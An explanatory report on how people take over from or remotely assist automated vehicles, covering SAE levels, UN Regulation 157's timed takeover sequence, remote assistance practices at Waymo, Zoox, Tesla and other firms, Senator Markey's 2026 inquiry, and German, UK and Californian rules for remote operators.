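# Human takeover and remote operation of automated vehicles in unfamiliar situations

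## Who takes over from an automated vehicle, and when

When a Waymo driverless taxi reaches a traffic signal that has lost power, its software treats the intersection as a four-way stop. Before crossing, the car may also send a "confirmation check" to a person in a remote center and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes this practice and reports that during a December 2025 blackout in San Francisco, so many cars sent requests at once that replies were delayed.

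In an automated vehicle, software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. According to Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, researchers and practitioners agree that current systems cannot handle every traffic situation that a human driver can. People therefore remain involved even when the driver's seat is empty. The person who takes over may sit behind the wheel or at a desk in another city, and may watch the road all the time or only when a signal sounds. Where that person sits and how closely they watch depend first on the kind of automation.

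### The SAE levels

The usual scale of driving automation comes from J3016, a standard published by the engineering body SAE International, and runs from Level 0 (no sustained automation) to Level 5. Each level describes who has to watch the road and who has to act when something goes wrong, but does not measure how well the system drives.

At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road throughout. This is still driver assistance, however capable the system feels to the driver. One example is General Motors' Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways. The driver must notice trouble, including trouble the system has missed, and act without waiting for a warning.

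Level 3 is the lowest level to which SAE applies the term automated driving system (ADS), meaning hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set conditions. The person in the driver's seat may look away from the road, but must resume driving when the system issues a takeover request, which it does when it nears the limit of its conditions or detects a fault. Under J3016, a Level 3 driver should also react to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a broken suspension part, even if no request comes, and so may not sleep. Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022, for slow traffic on motorways.

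At Level 4, nobody in the vehicle has to watch or act. The automated driving system (ADS) must handle its own failures and limits, if necessary by ending the trip. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, runs its service at this level. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system can drive.

Ending the trip means reaching a minimal risk condition. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, quote SAE, which defines it as "a stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The minimal risk maneuver is the driving that brings the vehicle to that condition, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder. Brettin and colleagues avoid calling the condition "safe" because a stopped car may face less risk than a moving one and still face too much.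 They also argue that blind braking does not qualify as a minimal risk maneuver, because a vehicle cannot minimize a risk that it has not assessed. In earlier work, several of them simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that, on their assumptions, this fallback could be considered unsafe.

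### Leaving the design conditions and meeting the unfamiliar

Level 3 and Level 4 systems work only within an operational design domain (ODD), which is the written set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, that engineers designed them for. According to Brettin and colleagues, when a system reaches the edge of its ODD, the standard ISO 34503 calls for either a minimal risk maneuver or a handover to a person who is ready to drive. J3016, however, allows a system to keep driving briefly when conditions change quickly, such as when snow covers the lane lines.

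An out-of-distribution situation is unlike those on which developers trained and tested the software. Nobody can list all such situations, and they may arise even when the vehicle is well within its operational design domain (ODD).

A vehicle can leave its operational design domain (ODD) without encountering anything unfamiliar, or encounter something unfamiliar while still inside it. A system designed only for highways leaves its ODD at every exit ramp, even if its software has processed thousands of similar ramps. A robotaxi on a permitted street, in daylight and dry weather, may come up behind a parade float that is shedding balloons. The ODD does not exclude the float, but nothing in the training data resembles it. A map shows the exit ramp miles ahead, so the highway system can issue its takeover request in good time. The float may trigger no request at all, because software can misclassify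 an unfamiliar object with high confidence and keep driving.

It is harder to tell whether a real incident happened at the border of a vehicle's ODD or inside it. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that on November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Brettin and colleagues use a construction site as their standard example of an ODD border, where the vehicle calls a remote operator for guidance. If Waymo's ODD excluded active work zones, its cars crossed the border without responding to it, and if the ODD included them, the cars failed inside it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles demanded that Waymo show that its cars detect and respond to construction zones, which applies in either case, since a car has to detect a problem before it can call an operator about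 it.

Dark traffic signals fit neither category well. Waymo had designed its cars to handle them, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 on the day of the blackout. The company had introduced the confirmation check as a precaution early in its deployment. Some calls for human help therefore reflect a company's caution, and their number can fall because the company changes its rules or because the software improves.

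### The four human roles

Four kinds of people may intervene, and the table shows the basic arrangement for each. "Time budget" means the time from a takeover request until the system stops driving or the vehicle reaches the hazard.

| Role | Who starts the intervention | What the person controls | What happens if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver (Level 2) | The driver, who has to notice the need, with or without a warning | Steering, brakes and accelerator | The system may continue into the hazard; some systems stop the car after repeated warnings |
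| Level 3 driver | The system, through a takeover request; the driver, after an obvious mechanical failure | Steering, brakes and accelerator, once the driver has taken over | The time budget runs out and the system tries to stop the vehicle |
| Remote assistant | Usually the vehicle, through a request; sometimes the assistant, on noticing a problem | Information, advice or permission, while the ADS keeps driving | The vehicle waits, or moves to a minimal risk condition |
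| Remote driver | The vehicle or the remote driver; on some services a person drives the whole trip remotely | Steering, brakes and accelerator, over a wireless link | The vehicle stays stopped; if the link fails on the move, an automatic fallback has to stop it |

Vehicles built for Level 4 sometimes have a supervising driver too. After the November ban, Waymo kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). These specialists do much the same job as the owner of a Level 2 car, but they are paid and usually trained.

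At Level 3, SAE's scale makes the driver the fallback and does not require the system to reach a minimal risk condition on its own if the driver fails to respond to a request to take over. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, goes further and requires a minimal risk maneuver in that case.

SAE defines remote assistance as help for an ADS to continue its trip, and a Level 4 vehicle must be able to stop without it. In principle, then, a remote assistant's failure to answer should delay the trip without making it unsafe. Fortune (2025) reports that automated vehicles are usually programmed to stop when they are uncertain, and InsideEVs reports that Waymo's cars froze in the blackout while they waited for replies. Waiting in a driving lane keeps a car's passengers out of a collision at the crossing, but it also blocks the vehicles behind, which may include a fire engine.

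The danger of losing contact with a remote driver depends largely on when it happens. If no one answers the initial request, the vehicle has normally already stopped, but if the connection degrades halfway through a construction site, the vehicle is moving among workers and machines. Brettin and colleagues point out that both fallbacks can then fail together, because the remote driver has lost control and the ADS is outside its ODD, where its designers cannot count on it to perform a proper minimal risk maneuver. The car might hit someone, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it. They propose permitting remote operation only where the vehicle can carry out a minimal risk maneuver by itself, using a system dedicated to that purpose. The safety argument would then depend less on the wireless network, whose reliability nobody can fully guarantee.

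### Where human input enters the vehicle

Remote assistance and remote driving are easy to confuse, partly because publications use the word "teleoperation" differently. Some use it for every kind of remote help and others only for remote driving, so J3016 avoids it. Insurance Journal (2025) uses it for all remote access across the industry, and gives the example of Waymo's "fleet response" agents, who answer questions sent by the car.

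Shi and colleagues, who work at German research institutes, universities and companies, locate the boundary inside the vehicle. They divide driving software into three stages:

- **Sense:** the software works out where the vehicle is, identifies the objects around it and predicts where they will move.
- **Plan:** it chooses a behavior such as waiting or overtaking, then a collision-free path, then a speed along that path.
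- **Act:** a controller turns the plan into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes.

Human input is remote assistance when the vehicle processes it only at the Sense or Plan stage, and the vehicle's own system still does the driving. Input that goes directly to the controller or actuators, at the Act stage, is remote driving.

The operator's equipment therefore does not determine whether the operator is assisting or driving. Shi and colleagues imagine a car that has classified a shadow as an obstacle. A remote operator, seated at a steering wheel and pedals, steers straight ahead. The operator has assisted if the vehicle's software takes this input as confirmation that the object is safe to drive over, then plans and executes its own movement, but has driven if the input directly moves the car. By this test, a person who clicks waypoints on a screen is also assisting, as long as the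 ADS checks the suggested path and can change or reject it. Shi and colleagues treat monitoring as part of both jobs rather than as a separate category.

The test is useful because it usually identifies who has to avoid a collision, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge an exception. If the assistant tells the vehicle that an area is drivable although the software has detected an object there, the vehicle may enter a place it would otherwise have avoided, outside its ODD, where its collision avoidance is no longer reliable. In that case, they require the assistant to monitor continuously. The assistant then carries much of a driver's burden without direct control of the vehicle. A serious error by remote staff can therefore cause a crash even if the company is right that they "only assist".

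An inspector watching the operator also could not tell which side of the boundary the work falls on without knowing how the vehicle processes the operator's input. This is even harder with newer systems that use a single neural network from camera image to driving command, because they may have no separate modules. Brettin and colleagues hold that such systems must still contain the same capabilities implicitly. Despite these difficulties, a criterion based on who executes the driving is more informative than a job title.

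### The timing problem

All four roles face a mismatch in response times. Driving software updates its picture of the road and its plan within milliseconds to tenths of a second. A driver who has looked away typically needs several seconds to look up, understand the scene and act. A control center may need seconds to minutes, because a request has to reach a free operator, who then has to make sense of an unfamiliar street through cameras. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels about 9 feet (3 meters) in a tenth of a second, 440 feet (134 meters) in five seconds and a mile (1.6 kilometers) in a minute. A remote assistant can therefore help a vehicle that has already stopped, or one that can keep itself out of danger while it waits, but cannot rescue one that is about to crash. When there is too little time for remote help, the vehicle has to manage alone, unless it detects the problem early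 enough to be able to wait.

### Driverless service in late 2026

These arrangements now operate at a large scale. Recall filings from November 2026 put Waymo's fleet at 4,488 vehicles, up from 3,871 in June, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch, which also reports 6 million driverless miles a week. Waymo says it provides more than half a million trips a week. It operates in 15 US cities, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). All of this driving is currently on surface streets because Waymo paused driverless freeway rides everywhere after the California ban. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027.

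In China, Baidu's robotaxi service Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October 2026 and covered about 34 million kilometers (21 million miles) of automated driving in the third quarter, according to *百度Q3财报*, a report on Baidu's results (杨, 2026). That distance may include driving with a human supervisor on board.

The amount of human help grows with mileage. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) uses California Public Utilities Commission data to report that Waymo recorded 161,824 remote assistance stops in the state in the third quarter of 2026. That is 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. If the rate held across all of Waymo's 6 million weekly miles, remote staff would handle about 29,000 stops a week. A fleet of 20,000 vehicles, each driving as much as Waymo's cars do now, would produce more than four times as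 many unless the rate falls.

### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on whether people can do what these roles demand is uneven. Calculations show how much time and how many staff an arrangement needs, if their assumptions hold. Laboratory tests measure how often software recognizes an unfamiliar scene, but only among scenes that researchers chose to show it. Experiments, mostly in simulators, time drivers and remote operators closely, but the participants know that nobody can get hurt. Road data cover a large amount of real traffic, though much of it comes from the companies themselves, and definitions of an "intervention" differ. Crash investigations reconstruct individual failures in detail but don't establish how common they are. During the San Francisco blackout, a large part of a fleet needed people at the same moment, a situation that few experiments could reproduce.

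## How takeover requests, remote assistance and remote driving are designed to work

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out the steps of a takeover in Level 3 cars, timed to the second. It covers "automated lane keeping systems", which drive a car along a motorway while the person behind the wheel does something else. To get a system approved, a carmaker must show inspectors that it follows these steps. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation, which entered into force in January 2021. The first version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h (37 mph). The current version allows up to 130 km/h (81 mph), but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself during a minimal risk maneuver. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

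No comparable text governs the steps of remote assistance or remote driving in the United States. Most public information about those steps comes from the companies that run these services.

### The Level 3 takeover

The sequence starts when the system reaches a limit, and limits are classified in the regulation by how much notice they give. For a planned event, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route, the system must issue the takeover request (a "transition demand" in the regulation) early enough for the car to stop before the exit even if the driver never responds. Unplanned events, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck, are ones that engineers expect to happen eventually but cannot say when or where. The system must issue the request as soon as it detects such an event or a fault that stops it from meeting the regulation.

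A driver who has fallen asleep or climbed into the back can't respond to a takeover request, so the system has to monitor the driver continuously. It issues a request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also detect at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the previous 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request.

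When the request begins, the car shows a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both. The regulation requires any film or game on the car's own screens to stop, but this doesn't apply to the driver's phone. Within four seconds, the warning must escalate and include a signal the driver can feel. The system keeps driving in the meantime and may slow down, but it may not stop the car unless the situation makes this necessary or a physical warning at very low speed causes the stop.

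The driver takes over by steering, or by using the brake or accelerator while holding the wheel. During a takeover request, taking hold of the wheel is enough if the car's sensors confirm that the driver is attentive, for instance that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Steering input has to exceed a threshold of force and duration, so an accidental knock should not count. Once the driver has taken over, the car may not automatically switch to a lesser form of assistance that keeps steering or holding speed, but emergency braking and stability control stay on.

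If the driver does not respond, the system starts the minimal risk maneuver, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request. It may start at once if the system or the vehicle has a severe failure, such as a loss of power supply. The car switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. It should stop where the risk is lowest, which may be the shoulder if the car can change lanes and is otherwise its current lane. The system then switches off, and the driver cannot use it again until the next engine start.

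At 60 km/h, a car that does not slow down during a ten-second takeover request covers 167 meters, then another 35 meters while braking. At 130 km/h the two distances are 361 and 163 meters, so the request for a planned event has to come more than half a kilometer before it. The system must wait at least ten seconds before it may stop waiting for the driver to take over, but this minimum does not guarantee that the road ahead will stay clear for that long.

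The regulation requires the system, rather than the driver, to respond to sudden hazards. If avoiding a collision would take braking of at least 5 m/s², the system must perform an emergency maneuver, braking at full force if necessary and steering around the obstacle where appropriate. It may delay handing over control until the danger has passed, and it continues driving afterwards.

The regulation even specifies which collisions the system has to avoid when another car cuts in. It must avoid them whenever the time to collision, at the moment the other car enters the lane, satisfies

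TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed between the two cars. The formula corresponds to a car that loses 0.35 seconds before its brakes take effect and then sheds the speed difference at 6 m/s². Suppose the automated car is traveling 36 km/h (10 m/s) faster than the one cutting in. The threshold is then about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 12 meters. The rule applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. In harder cases the system may fail to prevent the crash, but it may not respond by switching itself off. A driver looking up from a film could contribute nothing useful in 1.2 seconds, so it makes sense to leave the whole job to the software.

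The design is weakest in situations that nobody foresaw. Manufacturers must declare which types of situation will trigger a takeover request, and the software must recognize each one. If it misidentifies something unfamiliar, such as the parade float, the ten-second takeover period never begins. Where the regulation has no specific collision rule, it sets only the general standard that the system should limit the risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

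Few people will experience this sequence in a new car, because carmakers have largely abandoned Level 3. BMW's version worked only up to 60 km/h and, according to BMWBlog, not in construction zones, at toll plazas, in rain or below 3°C. BMW dropped it from the 7 Series with the 2026 facelift. S&P Global (2026) reported that Mercedes-Benz was expected to drop Drive Pilot from its revised S-Class and EQS, and that Stellantis had shelved its program in 2025. S&P blamed the high price of a feature that drivers could seldom use and that kept deactivating. The new Mercedes system for city streets is Level 2, as DeMattia notes in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*.

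China is the exception, but even there Level 3 cars are mostly on trial. *Changan Auto Deploys Level 3 Self Driving Fleet on Public Roads* (Caixin Global, 2025) describes 46 cars in Chongqing that individuals could not buy, and TechInsights (2026) said in April that the Chinese trials were not commercial launches. Volkswagen obtained a test permit in Hefei and is aiming for deliveries in 2027, according to *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026). General Motors plans to introduce Level 3 with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026). In late 2026, no carmaker appears to offer Level 3 to private buyers of new cars in Europe or the United States, so the industry's most carefully specified takeover procedure applies mainly to cars that people already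 own.

### One request from a Waymo car

Driverless services, by contrast, have grown, and they rely on people who assist the vehicles remotely. On February 3, 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent 14 questions about these people to seven companies: Waymo, Tesla, the robotaxi developers Zoox, May Mobility and Motional, the driving-software company Nuro and the truck developer Aurora. All seven replied in February and March. Aurora's reply, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), comes first in the published collection. Using the letters and the companies' web pages, readers can follow a request for remote help from start to finish.

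Waymo's *Fleet response* gives the example of a car approaching a construction site where cones in an unusual pattern might close either the left lane or the right one. The ADS sends a request for help, which it may do even when it could confidently proceed, according to Waymo's letter to Markey. Nobody at Waymo has been watching the car. Software passes the request to an available agent in the company's pool who is certified for that type of task.

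The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected. The agent can also rewind the video to see how the scene developed. The request is usually a question, in this case about which lane the cones are meant to close. Some questions are much simpler, such as whether a passenger has left the car or whether the cabin is clean. In harder cases the agent can tell the car to use a particular lane, or draw a suggested path for it.

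The car keeps control while it waits. Its software continues to process sensor data, and Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before the agent answers. When an answer arrives, the ADS treats it as additional information. It checks a suggested path against the current positions of other road users, and can follow the path, delay following it or reject it.

Waymo pointed Markey to a video in which a car delayed following an agent's suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter that route. When the road cleared, the car reversed to make space, the agent suggested that it rejoin the road, and it did. If the software finds no safe way forward, the car stops. It may later start driving again by itself, or a roadside crew may have to drive it away.

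Waymo says the average time between request and answer is "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the agent's thinking time. It says agents are not there to prevent collisions. After a collision, an alert should reach an operator in about 100 milliseconds, but the car should pull over even if no one confirms the collision.

A more senior group, the Event Response Team, works only in the United States and deals with crashes, police and towing. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a member of the team can also prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, until it is out of traffic. Under the test that Shi and colleagues propose, this is remote assistance only if the car's software still plans the movement. The tool may not qualify, because a command that fixes both speed and steering angle leaves the software little to plan. Waymo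 told Markey in February that nobody had used the tool outside training.

### How Zoox and others differ

Zoox, which Amazon owns, calls its remote staff "TeleGuidance tacticians". As at Waymo, a tactician assesses the scene or suggests a path, and the ADS decides whether and how to act on that input. But Zoox told Markey in its letter that its tacticians monitor the fleet, whereas Waymo insists that its agents do not. Tacticians also hear what the vehicle's microphones pick up and see the software's planned next move, which could matter a good deal because a plan is easier to correct when you can see it. Zoox still describes its staff as outside the loop until a vehicle sends a request, so the monitoring is not continuous supervision of each car.

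Zoox tracks how busy each center is. If it runs short of tacticians, it can call in more staff, move sessions elsewhere or take robotaxis out of service. Taking robotaxis out of service is the most reliable option because the company can always do it, but it means fewer rides.

At Motional, the vehicle usually stops first and sends a request with a proposed plan. A remote agent approves the plan or offers another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pick-up area. At May Mobility, staff approve maneuvers outside a set of behaviors the company has cleared in advance. These designs make the agent's job quicker, but they also encourage the agent to approve whatever the software proposes.

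Motional was the only company to describe how the work had changed. About 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, but only about 6% did by early 2026, because the software had become better at changing lanes and driving around objects. The total number of interactions may or may not have fallen, since these figures are only shares, but the remaining requests seem to be a different and possibly harder mix.

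### Remote driving at Tesla and Baidu

Tesla was the only one of the seven to say that its staff may drive a car remotely. According to its letter, an operator first sees a request in a queue and connects to the car when internal software assigns the request. The operator can then give advice, change the route, restart a system or nudge the car a short distance forward or back. The operator can take direct control only after everything else has failed and only when the car is traveling at 2 mph or less. The car then limits the operator to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla says that direct input can begin only from a standstill, a stricter rule, and does not explain the difference.

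Before accepting any command, the car is also supposed to check its connection quality and the health of its systems. Tesla allows remote driving so that a car stuck in a bad place can move within moments instead of waiting for a firefighter or a Tesla employee. Low speed is a sensible protection, because at 10 mph a car travels only about 1.3 meters (4 feet) during a 300-millisecond delay. But mistakes are still possible, and Tesla cars have crashed while remote operators were driving them.

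Baidu gives remote driving more prominence. Since 2020 it has presented what it calls a 5G remote driving service, in which an operator at a station with screens, a steering wheel and pedals takes control when the car's software cannot handle a situation. The car sends video over the mobile network and receives driving commands back. Markey did not write to Baidu, so there is no letter like Tesla's setting out its speed limits, delays or conditions for a handover. In its letter, Waymo contrasts itself with "other U.S. and Chinese companies" that use remote driving, which it says is far more sensitive to delay.

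### Which form suits which road

According to Hans and Walter (2025) in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, companies seem to choose between remote assistance and remote driving largely for engineering convenience. They argue that the choice should instead depend on where the vehicle drives and what its software cannot do there. Remote assistance is easier to add because the operator's input replaces part of the software's perception, and the rest of the driving software stays the same. Remote driving needs better video, a better connection and a full driving station.

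Hans and Walter examine a Level 4 truck that travels between freight hubs, mostly on highways, with a short stretch of ordinary streets at each end. They divide its surroundings into six layers: the road itself, fixed infrastructure such as signs and signals, temporary changes to either, moving objects, weather, and communications. For each layer, they ask what the ADS might fail to handle and which kind of help would solve the problem.

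Remote driving is better suited than remote assistance to temporary changes such as construction zones and crash scenes. A remote driver can quickly understand a rearranged road and drive through all of it, while a remote assistant usually has to wait until the truck has stopped and then guide it one piece of advice at a time. Stopping a truck to get advice can itself create a hazard. Remote driving is also better suited to a long stretch of street without lane markings, because assistance can resolve a single point of confusion but requires software that can already drive on that type of road.

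Weak mobile coverage favors remote assistance, because a stopped truck can wait for a dropped connection to return, while a moving truck under remote control cannot. Assistance is also good enough for rerouting ahead of a storm and for weigh stations and toll booths, where the difficulty is understanding an official's instructions. Heavy rain or snow on the road favors remote driving, although the remote driver may be relying on the same obscured cameras as the software.

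Neither remote driving nor remote assistance helps much when another road user does something unexpected. There is rarely time to hand over to a remote driver, and a remote assistant needs a more or less stationary scene. Hans and Walter conclude that the ADS has to handle most such situations alone or it cannot do the job at all. Regulation 157 likewise requires Level 3 systems to handle sudden hazards themselves.

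The comparison is an argument, not an experiment, and covers only one use case. Hans works for Vay, a Berlin company that sells remote driving, and the analysis is more favorable to remote driving than the robotaxi companies would be. It also counts handing over control while the vehicle is moving as a real advantage, but leaves it to future research to determine whether people can do this safely. If they cannot, a remotely driven truck would also have to stop before the handover, and much of the advantage on highways would disappear.

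### Staff and delays

Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The number of moving cars per agent is lower, because not every car is on the road at once. The fleet was driving over four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for every hour an agent spent on duty. No company could run a service with so few agents if its cars needed continuous remote driving, because a remote driver can drive only one car at a time.

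The 70 agents include the Event Response Team. About half of Waymo's agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. Waymo's letter to Markey lists operator-to-vehicle ratios among its trade secrets, although it also gives the number of agents and the size of the fleet. The figures date from February, and the fleet has since grown by about half.

Working conditions differ more between companies than job descriptions do. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, day or night. Those at May Mobility work shifts of under eight hours, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Both companies describe their schedules as ways to manage fatigue, but neither offers evidence that its schedule keeps people alert.

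Markey also asked about latency. The table shows the one-way delays from his office's report on the investigation, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Some come from later correspondence between his staff and the companies.

| Company | One-way latency | Where the remote staff work |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Withheld | Texas and Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms typically; 500 ms at worst | Michigan |
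| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to operator; 80 ms back | Nevada |
| Nuro | 200 ms | United States |
| Tesla | Withheld | Texas and California |
| Waymo | Median of 150 ms for US centers and 250 ms for those abroad | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | United States |

The figures are not strictly comparable, since some are medians, some are worst cases and Motional's differ by direction. Markey's office takes the spread as a sign that each company is setting its own safety threshold, and notes that Waymo's foreign centers have two-thirds more latency than its American ones. Waymo replies that network routes affect latency more than distance does, noting that its two American operations are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency.

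The dispute over milliseconds matters fairly little for remote assistance. Even at 250 milliseconds each way, transmission takes only half a second of an exchange that lasts several seconds. Most of the delay comes from a person looking at a screen and thinking. A more useful figure would be the longest time that a car has waited for an answer. Markey asked for worst-case times from request to human response, but Waymo gave only the average, which it described vaguely as "seconds". Latency matters far more for remote driving, where every steering correction arrives late. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that allows remote driving, disclosed no latency figure.

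### The dispute over "advice, not control"

The investigation became a public dispute on February 4, when Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee that some of the company's agents were in the Philippines. Representative Buddy Carter, a Georgia Republican, then asked the Department of Transportation to investigate what he called "remote vehicle operators" (Office of Representative Buddy Carter, 2026). Waymo rejects that description, and its letter says its agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". Other companies say much the same. Motional told Markey that it has no remote assistance operators, only "Remote Vehicle Assistance".

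The companies reasonably argue that if the software does all the driving and can reject any suggestion, a slow, distracted or badly informed agent should cause delays rather than deaths. If the connection is lost, the vehicle should stop at the roadside. Aurora says it has a formal safety requirement that a truck must remain safe when nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. On this view, a robotaxi consulting a person is no more scandalous than a truck driver calling a dispatcher. *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (Miller, 2026) defends the practice on similar grounds and urges people to get used to talking about a partnership between humans and vehicles.

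Markey's report accepts that most of the companies do not drive their cars remotely, but argues that they would still rely heavily on people if the cars often needed advice. It also argues that a car that pulls over when it loses contact with its operator evidently needs one. But such a car may need people only to finish its trip, not to avoid a collision. The report's stronger point is that the companies are assuming the car can always reach a safe stopping place without advice.

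A harder problem for the companies is that their software may not recognize bad advice, which they claim it will reject. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Software can reject such guidance when its sensors detect the conflict, as with the cyclist in Waymo's video. But a car often requests help because its software cannot interpret what the sensors detect. If the agent then gives the wrong answer about whether a lane is closed, the software may have no independent basis for rejecting it. The check therefore works well for avoiding objects but poorly when a scene is misunderstood, as in Markey's example of a Waymo car in Austin that illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.

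Waymo's agents in the Philippines hold Philippine driver's licenses and receive training in local American road rules. Markey's office objects that no other company lets so many staff work without a US license. Agents need to know the local rules when they interpret signs, cones and flashing lights, though the license would hardly matter if they only confirmed where objects are.

All seven companies refused to say how often people intervene. Aurora wrote that the frequency "varies". May Mobility warned that figures from different companies would not be comparable, and Tesla left the question out of its reply. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its software, because the software answers most of them itself. That may be true, but it can't be checked without the numbers Waymo withheld. California's counts of Waymo's remote assistance stops have since provided some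 of the missing data, but they do not show how many answers changed what the car did.

Markey then called for a federal investigation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), and his office announced a bill to set standards for latency, operators' location and qualifications, and reporting. Outside checks are still limited. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's program, spent several days at one of its centers and confirmed that the work met an industry definition of remote assistance. Such an audit can establish that agents receive the right training and advise instead of driving, but it does not measure how often their advice is right.

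Most of the statements in the companies' letters describe only what engineers intend the car to do when an agent is late, mistaken or disconnected. Motional stated that remote assistance had played no part in any crash or near miss, but no company reported how many wrong answers its agents give or how many of those the software catches. Regulation 157 is more exacting because inspectors test the car before approving it, but they cannot test whether an owner watching a film will be ready to drive ten seconds later.

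## What the law requires of remote operators

California requires a company that runs driverless cars to answer an emergency dispatcher's call within 30 seconds, but sets no time limit for answering a request from one of the company's own cars. Other countries' rules have similar gaps. Lawmakers often specify who may work as a remote operator, but seldom how quickly or how well that person must respond.

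| Rules | Measurable limits | Open-ended requirements | Who pays if the operator errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, technical supervisor (2021) | None for latency or vehicles per person | A "sufficiently stable" connection | The vehicle's keeper, through compulsory insurance |
| Germany, remote driver (December 2025) | In effect, one vehicle at a time | A connection good enough for safe driving | The keeper, and the remote driver on the same terms as any driver |
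| United Kingdom (2024) | None in the Act | An operator able to detect and deal with problems | The insurer, which can then recover the money from whoever was at fault |
| California (April 2026) | 30 seconds to answer emergency officials; two minutes to redirect a fleet | Enough staff, by the company's own method | Whoever is liable under ordinary negligence law; the company must show it can pay |
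| China (national guidance, 2023) | One remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis | Safe operation in areas the city approves | In Shenzhen, the vehicle's owner or manager |
| UN draft on automated driving systems (January 2026) | None for remote staff | A convincing safety case | Left to national law |

### Germany's two kinds of remote operator

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving allows Level 4 vehicles in approved areas if a "technical supervisor" is available. This person can switch off the automated driving system (ADS) and approve maneuvers, but does not steer. If a broken-down van blocks the lane and the vehicle could pass it only by crossing a solid line, the vehicle must enter a minimal risk condition, propose a maneuver and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The vehicle must not carry out any maneuver that would endanger someone, even if the supervisor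 has approved it.

The supervisor must assess these proposals, switch the system off as soon as the vehicle signals the need, and respond to fault warnings. Once the vehicle has stopped in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers and take any steps needed for traffic safety. A 2022 ordinance also sets qualifications, including a technical education (such as an engineering degree) and training on the vehicle, which are high demands for someone whose main task may be approving detours around obstacles such as a van.

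German law does not require the supervisor to watch each vehicle continuously, and it sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor and no numerical limit on latency. The vehicle must have a sufficiently stable and secure connection, and must reach a minimal risk condition by itself if the connection fails. The law therefore allows for a slow operator, provided that the vehicle can always stop safely without one.

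If the supervisor makes a mistake, the injured person can claim from the vehicle's keeper, who is liable even if not at fault. Liability for death and injury is capped at €10 million, twice the usual amount, and the keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor. The law presumes that a driver was at fault, but the supervisor is not legally the driver, so anyone suing the supervisor personally would have to prove negligence.

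A separate German ordinance has governed remote driving since December 1, 2025, as a five-year trial. A person who steers a car from a control station counts as its driver and has a driver's duties and liability. German law thus draws nearly the same line between assisting and driving as Shi and colleagues do, and the line has personal legal consequences for operators. A company could therefore change its staff's legal position by changing how the vehicle processes their input.

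### The United Kingdom and the United Nations

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle does not travel "autonomously" if a person is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A company therefore cannot make a weak system legally self-driving by having someone watch it from a remote center, ready to brake. It would have to show that the vehicle drives safely without that person.

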